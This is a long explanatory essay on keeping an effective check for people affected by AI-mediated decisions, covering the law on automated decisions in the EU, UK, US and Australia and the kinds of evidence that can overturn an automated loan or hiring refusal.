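# How to design AI deployments so that dissenters keep an effective check

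## What an effective check is and how AI changes it

An effective check is the power to delay, change or reverse a decision against the wishes of those who made it. Institutions that make decisions for other people usually give them some way to object. A shareholder can vote against a merger, a benefits claimant can appeal, and a tenant can complain to the housing office. Some of these routes can stop a decision, while others only record the objection.

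The people who need such a power include affected parties and dissenting stakeholders. An affected party is a person or group that bears the consequences of a decision, whether or not they helped make it, such as the benefits claimant. A dissenting stakeholder has a recognised interest in a decision and opposes it, but lacks the votes or rank to prevent it alone. A shareholder with three per cent of the stock is in roughly this position when they oppose a merger the board wants.

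Many of these decisions are now AI-mediated, meaning that an AI system makes them, recommends them, or shapes them by selecting and summarising what the deciders see. People usually keep the formal right to object when such a system is introduced, but their objections can stop having any effect if there is no longer an official who could change her mind or a file that contains the objection.

### Voice, explanation and recourse

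Organisations often offer things that resemble a check but lack its force. One is voice, the opportunity to state one's view. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how three governments asked the public for comments on AI policy. Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. No government had to change anything in response, and the comments did not make it into policy.

Explanation gives the affected party a reason. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, imagines a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She now knows why. She still cannot verify the data, test whether a different figure would have changed the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The organisation chooses what goes into an explanation, whereas in a real challenge the affected party directs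 the inquiry. (Stewart counts five points at which a challenge can fail, and a missing explanation is only one of them.)

Recourse is easier to mistake for a check, because it can end in a better decision. It is the ability to get that decision later by changing one's own circumstances, while accepting that the first decision was correct. Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision as wrong and have it reversed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) illustrates the difference with a refused loan. An applicant seeking recourse accepts that she would have defaulted and wants to become someone who would repay, while an applicant contesting the refusal maintains that she would have repaid.

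Recourse and challenge need different information. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) shows this with a job applicant called Kenji. The employer's model would have accepted Kenji if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. An employer that tells him only about the experience gives him honest advice for next time but withholds his grounds for a complaint. The problem is general, because recourse depends on things a person can change, while a discrimination claim usually depends on things they cannot. Recourse also assumes a cooperative relationship, whereas a challenge is adversarial, and the organisation may have good reason to prefer that nobody finds the error.

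Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They require only that this evidence be strong enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. That standard makes sense for a theory of explanations, but an effective check also requires that the review be able to reverse the decision, because otherwise it gives people only a voice. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lists voice and contestation separately, giving people subject to automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision.

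### When the system decides, recommends or summarises

Suppose that software now makes the loan decision. The lender's model uses salary, age and credit use to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay, and the software refuses everyone below a cut-off. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that choosing a cut-off means accepting in advance that some people who would have repaid will be refused. Wrong refusals are therefore expected even when the system works as intended. An applicant facing a loan officer could bring a payslip, explain the gap in her employment and ask for the manager. With the software, she has no official to persuade, and the employee who answers the telephone can read out her score but not change it. Stewart notes that lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker but cannot get testimony from an algorithm. However, a score of 0.73 against a cut-off of 0.80 makes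 it possible to test exactly what would have changed the outcome, which a loan officer's hunch does not, although this helps the applicant only if someone lets her run the test.

When a system only makes recommendations, an official can still reject them. The Home Office, the United Kingdom's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to pick out migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on documents about IPIC that the campaign group spent a year extracting. They show that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that a rejection stays open to change for longer. The Home Office, quoted by the data protection regulator (the ICO), says staff can accept or reject recommendations as they see fit and have no targets for either. It adds that IPIC applies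 business rules and is "not trained", so by a strict definition it may not count as AI. That hardly matters to the migrant, because even though he has an official to talk to, the official must do extra paperwork to reject the recommendation and agree with him.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected the wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort. The annotations did not affect anyone's right to stay in a country, so the size of the effect may not carry over to immigration officials. But IPIC's design also makes disagreement take extra effort. AI adds to the objector's task too, because an official can misuse a sound recommendation or make up for a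 bad one, as Huang and Grote observe before setting the case aside as too complicated. A person contesting the result therefore has to understand both the recommendation and what the official did with it.

A summarising system leaves the official in charge but changes what she reads. Asylum interviews in the UK can produce transcripts of 50 pages or more, which the Home Office has built a tool to summarise using a large language model. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that deciders who had the summaries spent 23 minutes less on each transcript, a reduction of 32 per cent, with no visible effect on the quality of decisions. But specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot didn't test what deciders do with a bad summary. The summaries also had no references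 to the transcript, which makes omissions harder to spot.

The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible, Norris (2026), stressed that decision-makers must still read all the evidence before they decide. Asked how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers, he pointed to regular quality checks and said that arrangements for feedback were being set out; he did not mention specialists reading each summary first. The main safeguard is therefore the duty to read everything, which conflicts with the tool's purpose of saving time. Some of the time saved may be harmless, since users described the summary as a refresher. But a claimant whose best answer is on page 31 of the transcript depends on a tired official reading that far. She is also unlikely to know about this risk, because the Home Office does not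 tell applicants when it uses these tools in their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*. A legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, reported by the immigration-law service EIN, adds that the independent inspector of borders and immigration has only limited oversight of the tools.

How much such summaries omit depends on the model. Researchers at the London School of Economics took real case notes from 617 adults in social care, swapped only the person's gender, and had language models produce 29,616 pairs of summaries. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma more often omitted women's needs or described them in milder terms, while Meta's Llama 3, a model of the same generation, did not use different language for men and women. Models can also underrepresent a view because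 it is rare, as dissent usually is. When *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave models 1,000 opinions on tariff policy to summarise, they represented minority opinions less well, which the study attributes to the small number of those opinions.

### Four structures that could serve as checks

Independent directors are board members with no ties to management or the controlling owner. They serve shareholders, especially those too small to protect themselves. Minority-elected directors are board members chosen by shareholders other than the controlling ones. These directors can vote, but they can bind the company only as part of a majority, unless the law or the company's own rules require their separate consent.

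An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints against an organisation, mostly from citizens about public bodies. Ombudsmen can usually recommend remedies but not order them. They are effective because they can get files that the complainant cannot see and publish what they find.

Contestable decision systems serve the individual subjects of decisions by building the challenge into the system and the procedure around it. Whether they bind depends on the authority of whoever hears the challenge. The fullest blueprint is the framework of contestable AI by design that Alfrink and colleagues drew from the research literature. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sets it out, a contestable system has five features:

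- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, for example a second system whose disagreement sends the case to a human
- interactive control over the system's decisions
- explanations of how the system behaves
- a way to request human review and intervention
- tools with which subjects or third parties can scrutinise the system

Six practices surround these features. Developers set safeguards in advance, let people with opposing interests argue over the design, assure quality before deployment and again after it, plan for risks in the wider setting, and submit to third-party oversight. The framework shows where people could raise a challenge, but its builders left testing it in real settings to later work. Its items differ greatly in how much they contribute to an effective check. Explanations and scrutiny tools produce evidence, and interactive control mostly belongs to the operator's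 own staff. A request for human review is the item that lets the subject of a decision get it reversed, but only if the reviewer may change the decision and can look beyond what the system supplied.

A testing right is a protected right to probe an AI system for faults without needing the operator's consent each time. Researchers and staff can use it directly, and everyone else benefits from what they find. It produces evidence that a court, a regulator or a newspaper may take up, but it gives testers no power to make binding decisions or even recommendations. Its advantage is that nobody has to complain before a fault can be found. A woman in the LSE study could not have seen from her own file that a man's would have read differently. The researchers could show this because they were able to run the models themselves. However, it remains unclear which models English councils use, so nobody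 can tie the result to a particular council's decisions.

### The case for strong checks and the case against

The simplest argument for a strong check is that decision-makers make mistakes and the people affected are well placed to notice them. Automation strengthens this argument because a model applies the same rule to thousands of cases, so one successful challenge can expose an error in all of them. Stewart argues that the organisation also benefits, because it learns about defects it would otherwise have missed.

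The other argument is legitimacy, and it comes from procedural-justice theory, the branch of psychology that studies when people regard a process as fair. Thibaut and Walker made voice central to the theory. Tom Tyler later found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the process gives them a hearing, neutrality, respect and reasons they can follow. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) describes how a thorough explanation helps people judge whether a procedure is just, and how the outcome seems fairer to them if they think it is. However, *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that explanation may fail to give people a voice if they have no option to contest the decision. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites an experiment in which people dividing goods within a group rated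 the result as fairer when they could correct or appeal it. It also reports that an appeal to the original decider seems less fair than an appeal to someone new. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), autonomy was the recurring theme when study participants from the lending site Kiva discussed fairness.

All of this measures how fair a process seems, which an organisation can improve without correcting any errors. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats legitimacy as a belief held by the governed. It cites survey evidence from China that legal formalities alone raised perceived legitimacy even for online censorship, though by less than signs of fair treatment did. An appeal that never changes an outcome might gain some acceptance in the same way, at least until people notice. Abiri's safeguards are conditions for correcting errors: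 the provider must not control which cases the reviewer hears, nobody can deny the reviewer the record, and a ruling must lead visibly to a remedy. The legitimacy argument therefore supports a strong check only where the check also corrects wrong decisions, and otherwise supports a process that only looks fair.

Strong checks can cause delay, obstruction and expense. Someone with the power to block a decision may use it only to get paid for stepping aside, and the three-per-cent shareholder is not always the wronged party. People can also use what they learn about a system to game it. The Home Office gave that reason for withholding details of IPIC, and Privacy International replied that knowing what kinds of recommendation a tool makes does not reveal how to manipulate it. Checking for discrimination can also require a lot of testing. Huang and Grote note that a model might reject someone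 for being neither white nor male, even though changing either trait alone would make no difference, so ruling out discrimination means testing combinations of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits already give 1,023 combinations. Some philosophers also object that such demands hold algorithms to a standard that human decision-makers never met. Stewart gives the best reply, which is that a human can at least be questioned and that a machine's errors repeat at scale.

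How these considerations balance depends on the decision. Suppose a council makes 1,000 decisions a year to reduce someone's home care, and 50 of them are wrong. Any objection suspends the cut for a month while a reviewer looks at the case. Two hundred people object, including 30 of the 50, and the reviewer never errs. The check then corrects 30 wrong decisions, misses 20 because nobody objected, and delays 170 sound ones, with the council paying for an extra month of care in each. That seems worthwhile for home care, but it might not be if the suspension lasted a year or the decisions were about parking permits. Anyone judging the check needs to know how many wrong decisions it corrects and how many sound ones it delays, and should also ask how many wrong ones it misses.

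## Find out who can object and where the objection would fail

The designer of a check should first list the people the decision affects. For each person, the list should show whether they have standing, meaning the right to bring a challenge that an official or court must hear, and where their challenge would fail. If an employer uses software to score job applications, the list should include the applicants it rejects, including those removed by a yes-or-no question before scoring. A hiring manager who thinks the scores are wrong belongs on the list as a dissenting stakeholder, although data-protection law gives her no right to challenge a decision about someone else. Older applicants should also be listed as a group, since one applicant's file may not reveal a pattern against all of them.

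### The five points of failure

The five points at which Stewart thinks a challenge can fail are a practical way to fill in the last column:

- There are no reasons. An employer rejects an application and says nothing more.
- There are reasons but no evidence. The refused loan applicant knows the lender's reason but cannot check it.
- There is evidence but no forum. A platform removes a post and gives the user a timestamp, but has no appeal procedure.
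- There is a forum but no standard. A platform's review panel publishes no criteria and does not follow its earlier decisions, so users cannot tell what would persuade it.
- There is a standard but no remedy. A credit bureau agrees that a record is wrong and leaves it unchanged.

Laws that require explanations address the missing reasons, the point where Stewart finds most research and regulation concentrated. He presents the points as stages of a pipeline, each depending on the one before, but real cases are less orderly. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a risk score from a tool called COMPAS, and he took his objection to the state's supreme court. He had a forum, but he could not verify his score or compare it with other defendants' scores, and in 2016 the supreme court upheld the use of the tool. A designer should therefore check all five points for each person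 on the list, even after finding one that looks sound.

### What happened in 168 legal cases

Stewart also collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025, most of them American, in which an algorithm played a material part in a decision against someone. He counted a case as a success if it ended in a judgment or injunction for the challenger, a regulator's formal finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Forty-eight cases were still running. In the rest, challengers with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and challengers with none succeeded in 1 of 11. That one success did not depend on evidence. California's unemployment agency reversed mass account lockouts in 2021 after a public outcry and pressure from legislators. In four cases the challengers received a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and they lost all four.

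Stewart classes six cases against online platforms as having full access to evidence, yet the plaintiffs lost all of them. He attributes this to Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, although he also lists one case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under the Anti-Terrorism Act. "Full access" also seems too generous a label, because courts dismissed suits such as *Force v. Facebook* and *Herrick v. Grindr* before the stage at which plaintiffs normally obtain documents. Even so, better evidence will not save a type of claim that the law rejects outright, so a designer who wants those objections to count must provide a forum outside the courts.

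As Stewart himself warns, we can't conclude that giving people evidence would raise their chances from 9 per cent to 93. Lawyers turn away clients whose cases they cannot prove, so many hopeless challenges never reach a court. Challengers who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case, which removes a likely defeat from the figures. A judge may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong.

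The coding makes this worse. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. The access variable therefore partly measures how strong the case was. Stewart also did all the coding alone. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, his access codes matched in 47, but that doesn't show whether another coder would have agreed with him.

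His appendix lists 14 finished cases without access, not 11. The three extra ones appear to be disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, which his main text describes as failures despite access. Counting them as cases with access barely changes the success rate. According to the appendix's notes, three of the defeats were brought by or for Uber and Lyft drivers and ended in arbitration rulings, and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action. Those challengers seem to have lacked a forum that would hear them, and access to the algorithm might have made no difference. The survey is a useful record of where challenges get stuck, but it can't support a forecast of what a new right to evidence would achieve.

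### What the law gives objectors in December 2026

The GDPR's Article 22 rights to human intervention, a hearing and a challenge apply only when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice has read this fairly broadly. In its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision even if a lender makes the final decision, at least where the lender relies heavily on the score. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the court confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of an automated decision's logic and result. Stewart objects that the SCHUFA ruling left open whether people may test the system that scored them.

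Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, the Union's 2024 law on AI systems, has a wider trigger. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it applies even when a human makes the final choice. It covers most of the systems in the Act's Annex III, which lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The affected person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not entitle her to a review or a reversal, so on its own it gets her past only the first of Stewart's five points.

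It is hard to say whether people can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a client guide from the law firm A&O Shearman, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for provisions that were not postponed. On that reading, the right is already in force. But the postponed rules include most of Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, so an employer could argue that no system has that status before December 2027. The Article 26 duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them is also postponed.

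Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls this treatment of existing systems a structural gap in the law. A private employer that keeps its old scoring tool might never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation. A designer should not count on Article 86 until a court has settled these questions.

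The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the old text, an organisation could make solely automated decisions only with explicit consent, where a contract made them necessary, or where the law required or authorised them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps that restriction only for decisions that use special category data, such as health or ethnicity, according to the ICO's *Key findings*. Other solely automated decisions are lawful if the organisation tells people about them, lets them make representations, offers human review and allows a challenge. These rules have applied since 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Recruitment Rewired* (2026). A rejected job applicant can still contest the decision, but she can usually no longer object that the employer wasn't allowed to automate it.

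American law works sector by sector. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a consumer refused by a lender must be told the specific factors behind the refusal and can dispute the underlying data. Stewart notes that the consumer still cannot find out whether correcting a disputed debt would change the lender's decision. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools, but an audit describes how a tool treats whole groups, which does little to help an applicant contest her own rejection. State legislatures are writing broader rules, but their start dates can change. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, then decided in 2025 to delay its start. A company operating across the United States has to check the law in each state where its applicants live.

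### When a manager signs the decision

Article 22 and its British replacement apply only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a human to the process. That is acceptable if the human really decides. Under the new British wording, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Under the practical test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Helping to configure the model does not count, because that happens long before anyone applies.

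The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* compares this test with what employers do, drawing on conversations with more than 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated ones. In one case study, a manager can see each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. She is trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those red rejections solely automated, even though she clicks to reject each candidate. Candidates for the same job can therefore have different legal rights depending on how long a manager looked at their answers.

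The number of applications largely explains why a manager only glances at each one. The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places. If its tool marked 6,000 of them red, a manager would need 300 hours to spend three minutes on each, but only a little over eight hours to spend five seconds on each. An employer that bought the tool to save time is unlikely to pay for the 300 hours.

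The ICO's findings do not show how common the problem is across the whole economy, because the employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them or study what happened to candidates. Employers who agree to talk to a regulator about their hiring are probably not the most careless ones, which suggests that the problem is at least as common elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 human-resources professionals said that they automated rejections entirely.

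An objector, then, keeps her legal rights even if a manager's approval was only a token one, but in practice she can still lose them. Employers who believed they were making no automated decisions had not set up the required safeguards, and their privacy notices often gave only general information or pointed to a supplier's policy. A rejected applicant who wants to rely on those safeguards must show that the manager barely looked at her file, but only the employer knows how long the manager spent on it. She may do better with the ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO found at many of these employers.

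Some applicants fall outside the rules even when no human signs off on the outcome. Many employers begin with what recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The ICO does not regard the result as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone. That makes sense for the rule itself, but an applicant who ticked the wrong box, or whose overseas qualification matched neither answer, is rejected just as surely as one with a low score.

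A designer can avoid most of these disputes by attaching the safeguards to the outcome. Everyone whom the organisation turns down would get notice, reasons, a human review on request and a route of challenge, however much of the decision was automated. The obvious objection is cost. Stewart estimates that Americans bring about 8 million credit-record disputes a year among 200 million people with active credit, or 4 per cent. If the 9,900 unsuccessful applicants at the ICO's example company objected at that rate, it would have about 400 reviews to do. At 15 minutes each they would take 100 hours. Job applicants may object more often than borrowers do, especially if objecting is easy, but the number would have to rise a great deal before reviews cost more than reading every application properly in the first place. (Whether the reviewers would catch the errors is a separate matter.)

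### Whether anyone tells the affected party

People can use all these rights only if they know there is something to contest. In Australia, 64 federal statutes authorise 23 agencies to use automated decision-making, in areas that include social security and migration. In October 2025, the country's information commissioner (the OAIC) searched the agencies' websites to see whether an ordinary member of the public could find out if they used it. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies disclosed using automated decision-making, nine mentioned it without confirming any use, and ten did not mention it.

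Some of the 19 agencies that disclosed nothing may not automate decisions at all, since an agency can have the authority to automate and never use it. The OAIC did not ask them. It looked for outside evidence, such as press articles and independent reviews, and found signs of undisclosed use at two agencies. It could not tell whether the other 17 used automation. Four of the six known or likely users had therefore disclosed it, which is a better record than four of 23, although journalists and reviewers may have missed some users. The other results are harder to excuse. The four agencies that disclosed their use were unclear about how they used automation, and none of the 23 had published a policy or guidelines on automated decisions.

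Commissioner Elizabeth Tydd, quoted in GovTech Review's *APS disclosure of automated decision-making could be improved* (2026), said that Australia's publication scheme already requires agencies to make this kind of information public. Section 10 of the country's Freedom of Information Act gives that duty some force by barring agencies from applying an unpublished rule or practice to the disadvantage of anyone who could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing about it. That might help a claimant who would have filled in a form differently had she known how a program would process it, but it would not help someone who could have done nothing differently.

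Publishing a policy also doesn't ensure that the person concerned learns of it. A claimant who is refused is unlikely to search the agency's website for its information plan. The notice belongs in the decision letter, next to the deadline for objecting.

### Who can object on behalf of a group

Most people never object, and those who do usually see only their own case. Public agencies can look across many cases. In Stewart's survey, government agencies had access to evidence in all 34 of the finished cases they brought, while people who had private lawyers or represented themselves had it in 23 of 32. In the best-known example, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compared results across applicants to show that a tutoring company, iTutorGroup, was filtering out older people. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

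For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and asked them to advise someone whom a welfare agency had flagged for possible fraud. Their answers distinguished individual from collective challenges, and courts from other channels. The scenario was based on a model that France's family-benefits agency, the CAF, applies to 13 million households, flagging 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. A flagged household can dispute what the investigator finds, but judging whether the model flags marginalised people too often requires looking at other households as well. Campaign groups raised that issue publicly in October 2024. The experts also cautioned that explanations and challenges achieve little if the policy behind the system is flawed, which applies to every route in this section.

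In the EU, several kinds of body can act for a group:

- Consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026, as A&amp;O Shearman notes. A borrower is a consumer. A job applicant or a benefits claimant probably is not, which leaves out many of the people in Annex III's territory.
- Non-profit groups can bring data-protection complaints for people who authorise them to, under Article 80 of the GDPR. Each member state decides whether a group may act without such a mandate.
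- Equality bodies and other public authorities that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices the Act. That authority must ask the provider or deployer for them where necessary.

The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems built on general-purpose models, as well as AI systems in the largest online platforms. It can also open an investigation after a complaint. Its new procedural rules give the company under investigation access to the file but give the complainant no such right, so the complainant may have to wait for the published decision to learn what the inspectors found.

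The list for a British employer using the red, amber and green tool might begin as follows. A better rejection letter would help the first person listed but hardly anyone else.

| Who objects | What they can rely on | Where the objection would probably stop |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant rejected after a glance | Notice, representations, human review and challenge under the 2025 Act | At the evidence: she cannot show how long the manager looked |
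| Applicant removed by a yes-or-no question | The employer's ordinary complaints procedure, if it has one | At the forum: the ICO does not count this as a decision |
| Older applicants as a group | Discrimination law | At the evidence: nobody among them can compare the scores |
| Campaign group acting for applicants | The applicants' own data-protection rights, with their authorisation | Before it starts: applicants who do not know about the tool will not come forward |
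| Hiring manager who distrusts the scores | Whatever internal procedure the employer provides | At the forum, or at the remedy if her superiors may ignore her |

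## Give objectors evidence that can overturn a decision

An applicant who gets a hearing needs evidence that could change the decision, because a lender told only that its refusal was unfair has no reason to reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues identify which facts would give the lender a reason. Their account covers yes-or-no decisions based on a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a student cheated. They first distinguish two senses in which such a decision can be right.

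### Two senses of a correct decision

Suppose Ruth applies for a £6,000 loan from a lender that wants to lend only to people who will repay. Let y = 1 if she would repay and y = 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision is to approve her if y = 1 and refuse her if y = 0. "Normatively correct" here means correct given the lender's own aim.

When Ruth applies, the lender can see her features, x, such as her income, debts and years in the job, but not y. The most it could learn from those features is p(x), the probability that someone who has them repays. It therefore picks a cut-off, τ, and accepts the resulting mistakes. The epistemically correct decision is to approve the loan if p(x) is above τ. Suppose τ is 0.80. If 84 of every 100 people with Ruth's features repay, she should get the loan. If only 78 do, the lender should refuse all 100, even though 78 of them would have repaid.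 A refusal can therefore be epistemically correct but normatively wrong, as most refusals just below a high cut-off are.

The lender doesn't know p(x) either, so it uses a model to estimate it from its records about Ruth, which may be wrong. It approves a loan if the estimate is above 0.80. Ruth's estimate is 0.76, so the lender refuses her.

A decision to refuse an applicant is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct decision, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Two weaker levels of contestability concern errors about applicants with similar features.

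| Level | What has gone wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The refusal does not match what her true features warrant | Wrong feature values, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender would decide wrongly for some set of features close to hers | Counterfactual explanations, Anchors |
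| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some set of features close to hers | LIME |

If the records are accurate, an epistemically wrong decision implies both lower levels. But neither of them implies that Ruth's own refusal was wrong, so neither obliges the lender to reverse it.

### Why an explanation shows only a nearby error

The last two rows of the table contain three common methods of explaining a model's output. All three vary the input and observe how the output changes. The result is evidence of an error only when it conflicts with some rule of thumb about how such decisions should be made.

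A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the features that would have flipped the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit dataset, which holds 1,000 borrowers, and found a refused applicant who had asked for 1,344 and would have been approved for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not turn a bad risk into a good one. Two applications so alike ought to get the same answer, so one of the answers is wrong, but it may be the approval. (They had let the tree overfit on purpose. It was right 68 per cent of the time, when approving everybody would have been right about 70 per cent of the time.)

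In their toy model, each applicant has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, which is also the true chance of repaying, and the cut-off for approval is 0.5. A faulty model outputs 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while one at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. The refusal was correct, and the error that the counterfactual exposes is the approval, since that applicant's true chance of repaying is only 0.26.

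LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) runs the model on many random variations of a case, fits a straight-line formula to the outputs, and reports a weight for each feature. For the same German applicant, the loan amount had a positive weight, so asking for more appeared to help. If larger loans are actually riskier and the formula fits closely enough, some of the model's estimates for similar cases must be wrong, though they may all still fall on the right side of the cut-off. In the toy model, estimates around x = 0.60 fall as x rises, when they should rise, but the model still correctly approves everyone between 0.50 and 0.70.

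Anchors are sets of conditions under which the model's decision hardly ever changes among similar cases. In a second decision tree, applicants with a certain current-account status and a loan term above 31 months were always refused, and 83 borrowers in the training data met both conditions. Suppose someone believes that applicants with long loans and a certain level of savings deserve approval. Ten of the 83 also fit that description, so if the belief is sound, the model is wrong about those ten. That wouldn't show whether it is wrong about the other 73. An applicant among the ten has a stronger case than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest, because their counterexample concerns someone who doesn't fit both descriptions. But her proof depends on the belief about savings, which the lender would first have to accept.

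Rules of thumb are also often wrong. A lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old, and people with very high incomes are sometimes self-employed with volatile earnings. Almost every model makes some errors, so a lender can accept everything an explanation reveals and still uphold the refusal.

### Evidence that bears on the decision itself

Wrong feature values are the simplest ground for reversal. Ruth's file lists debts of £9,600, including a £4,000 loan she paid off in March. She sends the closing statement, and the lender reruns the model with debts of £5,600. The estimate rises from 0.76 to 0.83, so the lender should reverse its refusal. This argument assumes the model is sound, but the lender can hardly deny that without casting doubt on all its other decisions. To make the argument, Ruth needs to see her record and have the lender rerun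 the model. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank holds a wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would alert her to the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. Asking her to check the record would be easier and much more reliable.

Now suppose the debts were right and the estimate of 0.76 stands. Ruth has paid her rent on time for six years, and the model has no field for rent. Of every 100 people with her recorded features, 76 repay, but of every 100 who also have such a rent history, 88 do. Her rent history is overruling evidence, which adds a fact the model left out without showing that its estimate from the recorded features was wrong. The lender will rarely know the 88 figure because it has never collected rent histories, so Ruth has to persuade a person who can weigh them. Yaojun, a patient in Huang and Grote's paper, has the same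 kind of case. A hospital's model rates him at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegans often lack iron. But he has thalassaemia, which tends to leave him with too much iron.

Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that extra evidence cannot increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The proof works for a cut-off of 50 per cent but fails at 80 per cent. If 200 applicants each have an 85 per cent chance of repaying, the lender approves them all, and 30 default. Rent histories then divide them into 100 people with a 95 per cent chance and 100 with a 75 per cent chance. The lender now approves only the first group, of whom 5 default. It refuses the second, of whom 75 would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 30 to 80.

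The lender still gains by its own standard. A cut-off of 0.80 implies that a default is four times as bad as turning away a good customer, and with that weighting the harm falls from 120 to 95. The applicants as a group, however, are worse off. So it makes sense to let people volunteer evidence about themselves, but the theorem doesn't justify a lender gathering more data on everybody for the applicants' sake.

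Predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models disagree about the same person, comes from arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by its usual procedure and all of them meet its accuracy standard. Given Ruth's features, 62 lead to refusal and 38 to approval. Whichever answer is right, at least 38 models are wrong about her. The formal result is that, for any person, the chance that the procedure produces a wrong decision is at least the smaller of the two shares.

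The split shows that the lender's procedure is unreliable for someone like Ruth, but not which side is right. It doesn't mean there is a 38 per cent chance that refusing her was wrong, because if she should be refused, the 38 approving models are the mistaken ones. Freiesleben and colleagues count the split among the grounds for reversal, but by itself it seems a better ground for making the decision again with more evidence.

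The measure also depends on the lender drawing enough models, and drawing them at random without regard to Ruth's features. If one model in ten would disagree, a set of five will be unanimous about 59 per cent of the time, while a set of 50 almost never will.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to all this evidence. They read the right to express one's point of view as covering overruling evidence, which is close to the text. They also read the right to an explanation as covering reruns and predictive multiplicity, with support from a recital under which organisations should minimise errors. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own, so a court would have to adopt the second reading before Ruth could rely on it.

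### Enough for a review or enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote also want people to check their own records, add facts the model missed and put their own questions to it. But they ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, so the applicant who would have been approved for 38 more could probably meet their standard, even though she could not prove that the refusal was wrong. A process could sensibly use both standards, requiring less evidence to get a review than to win it.

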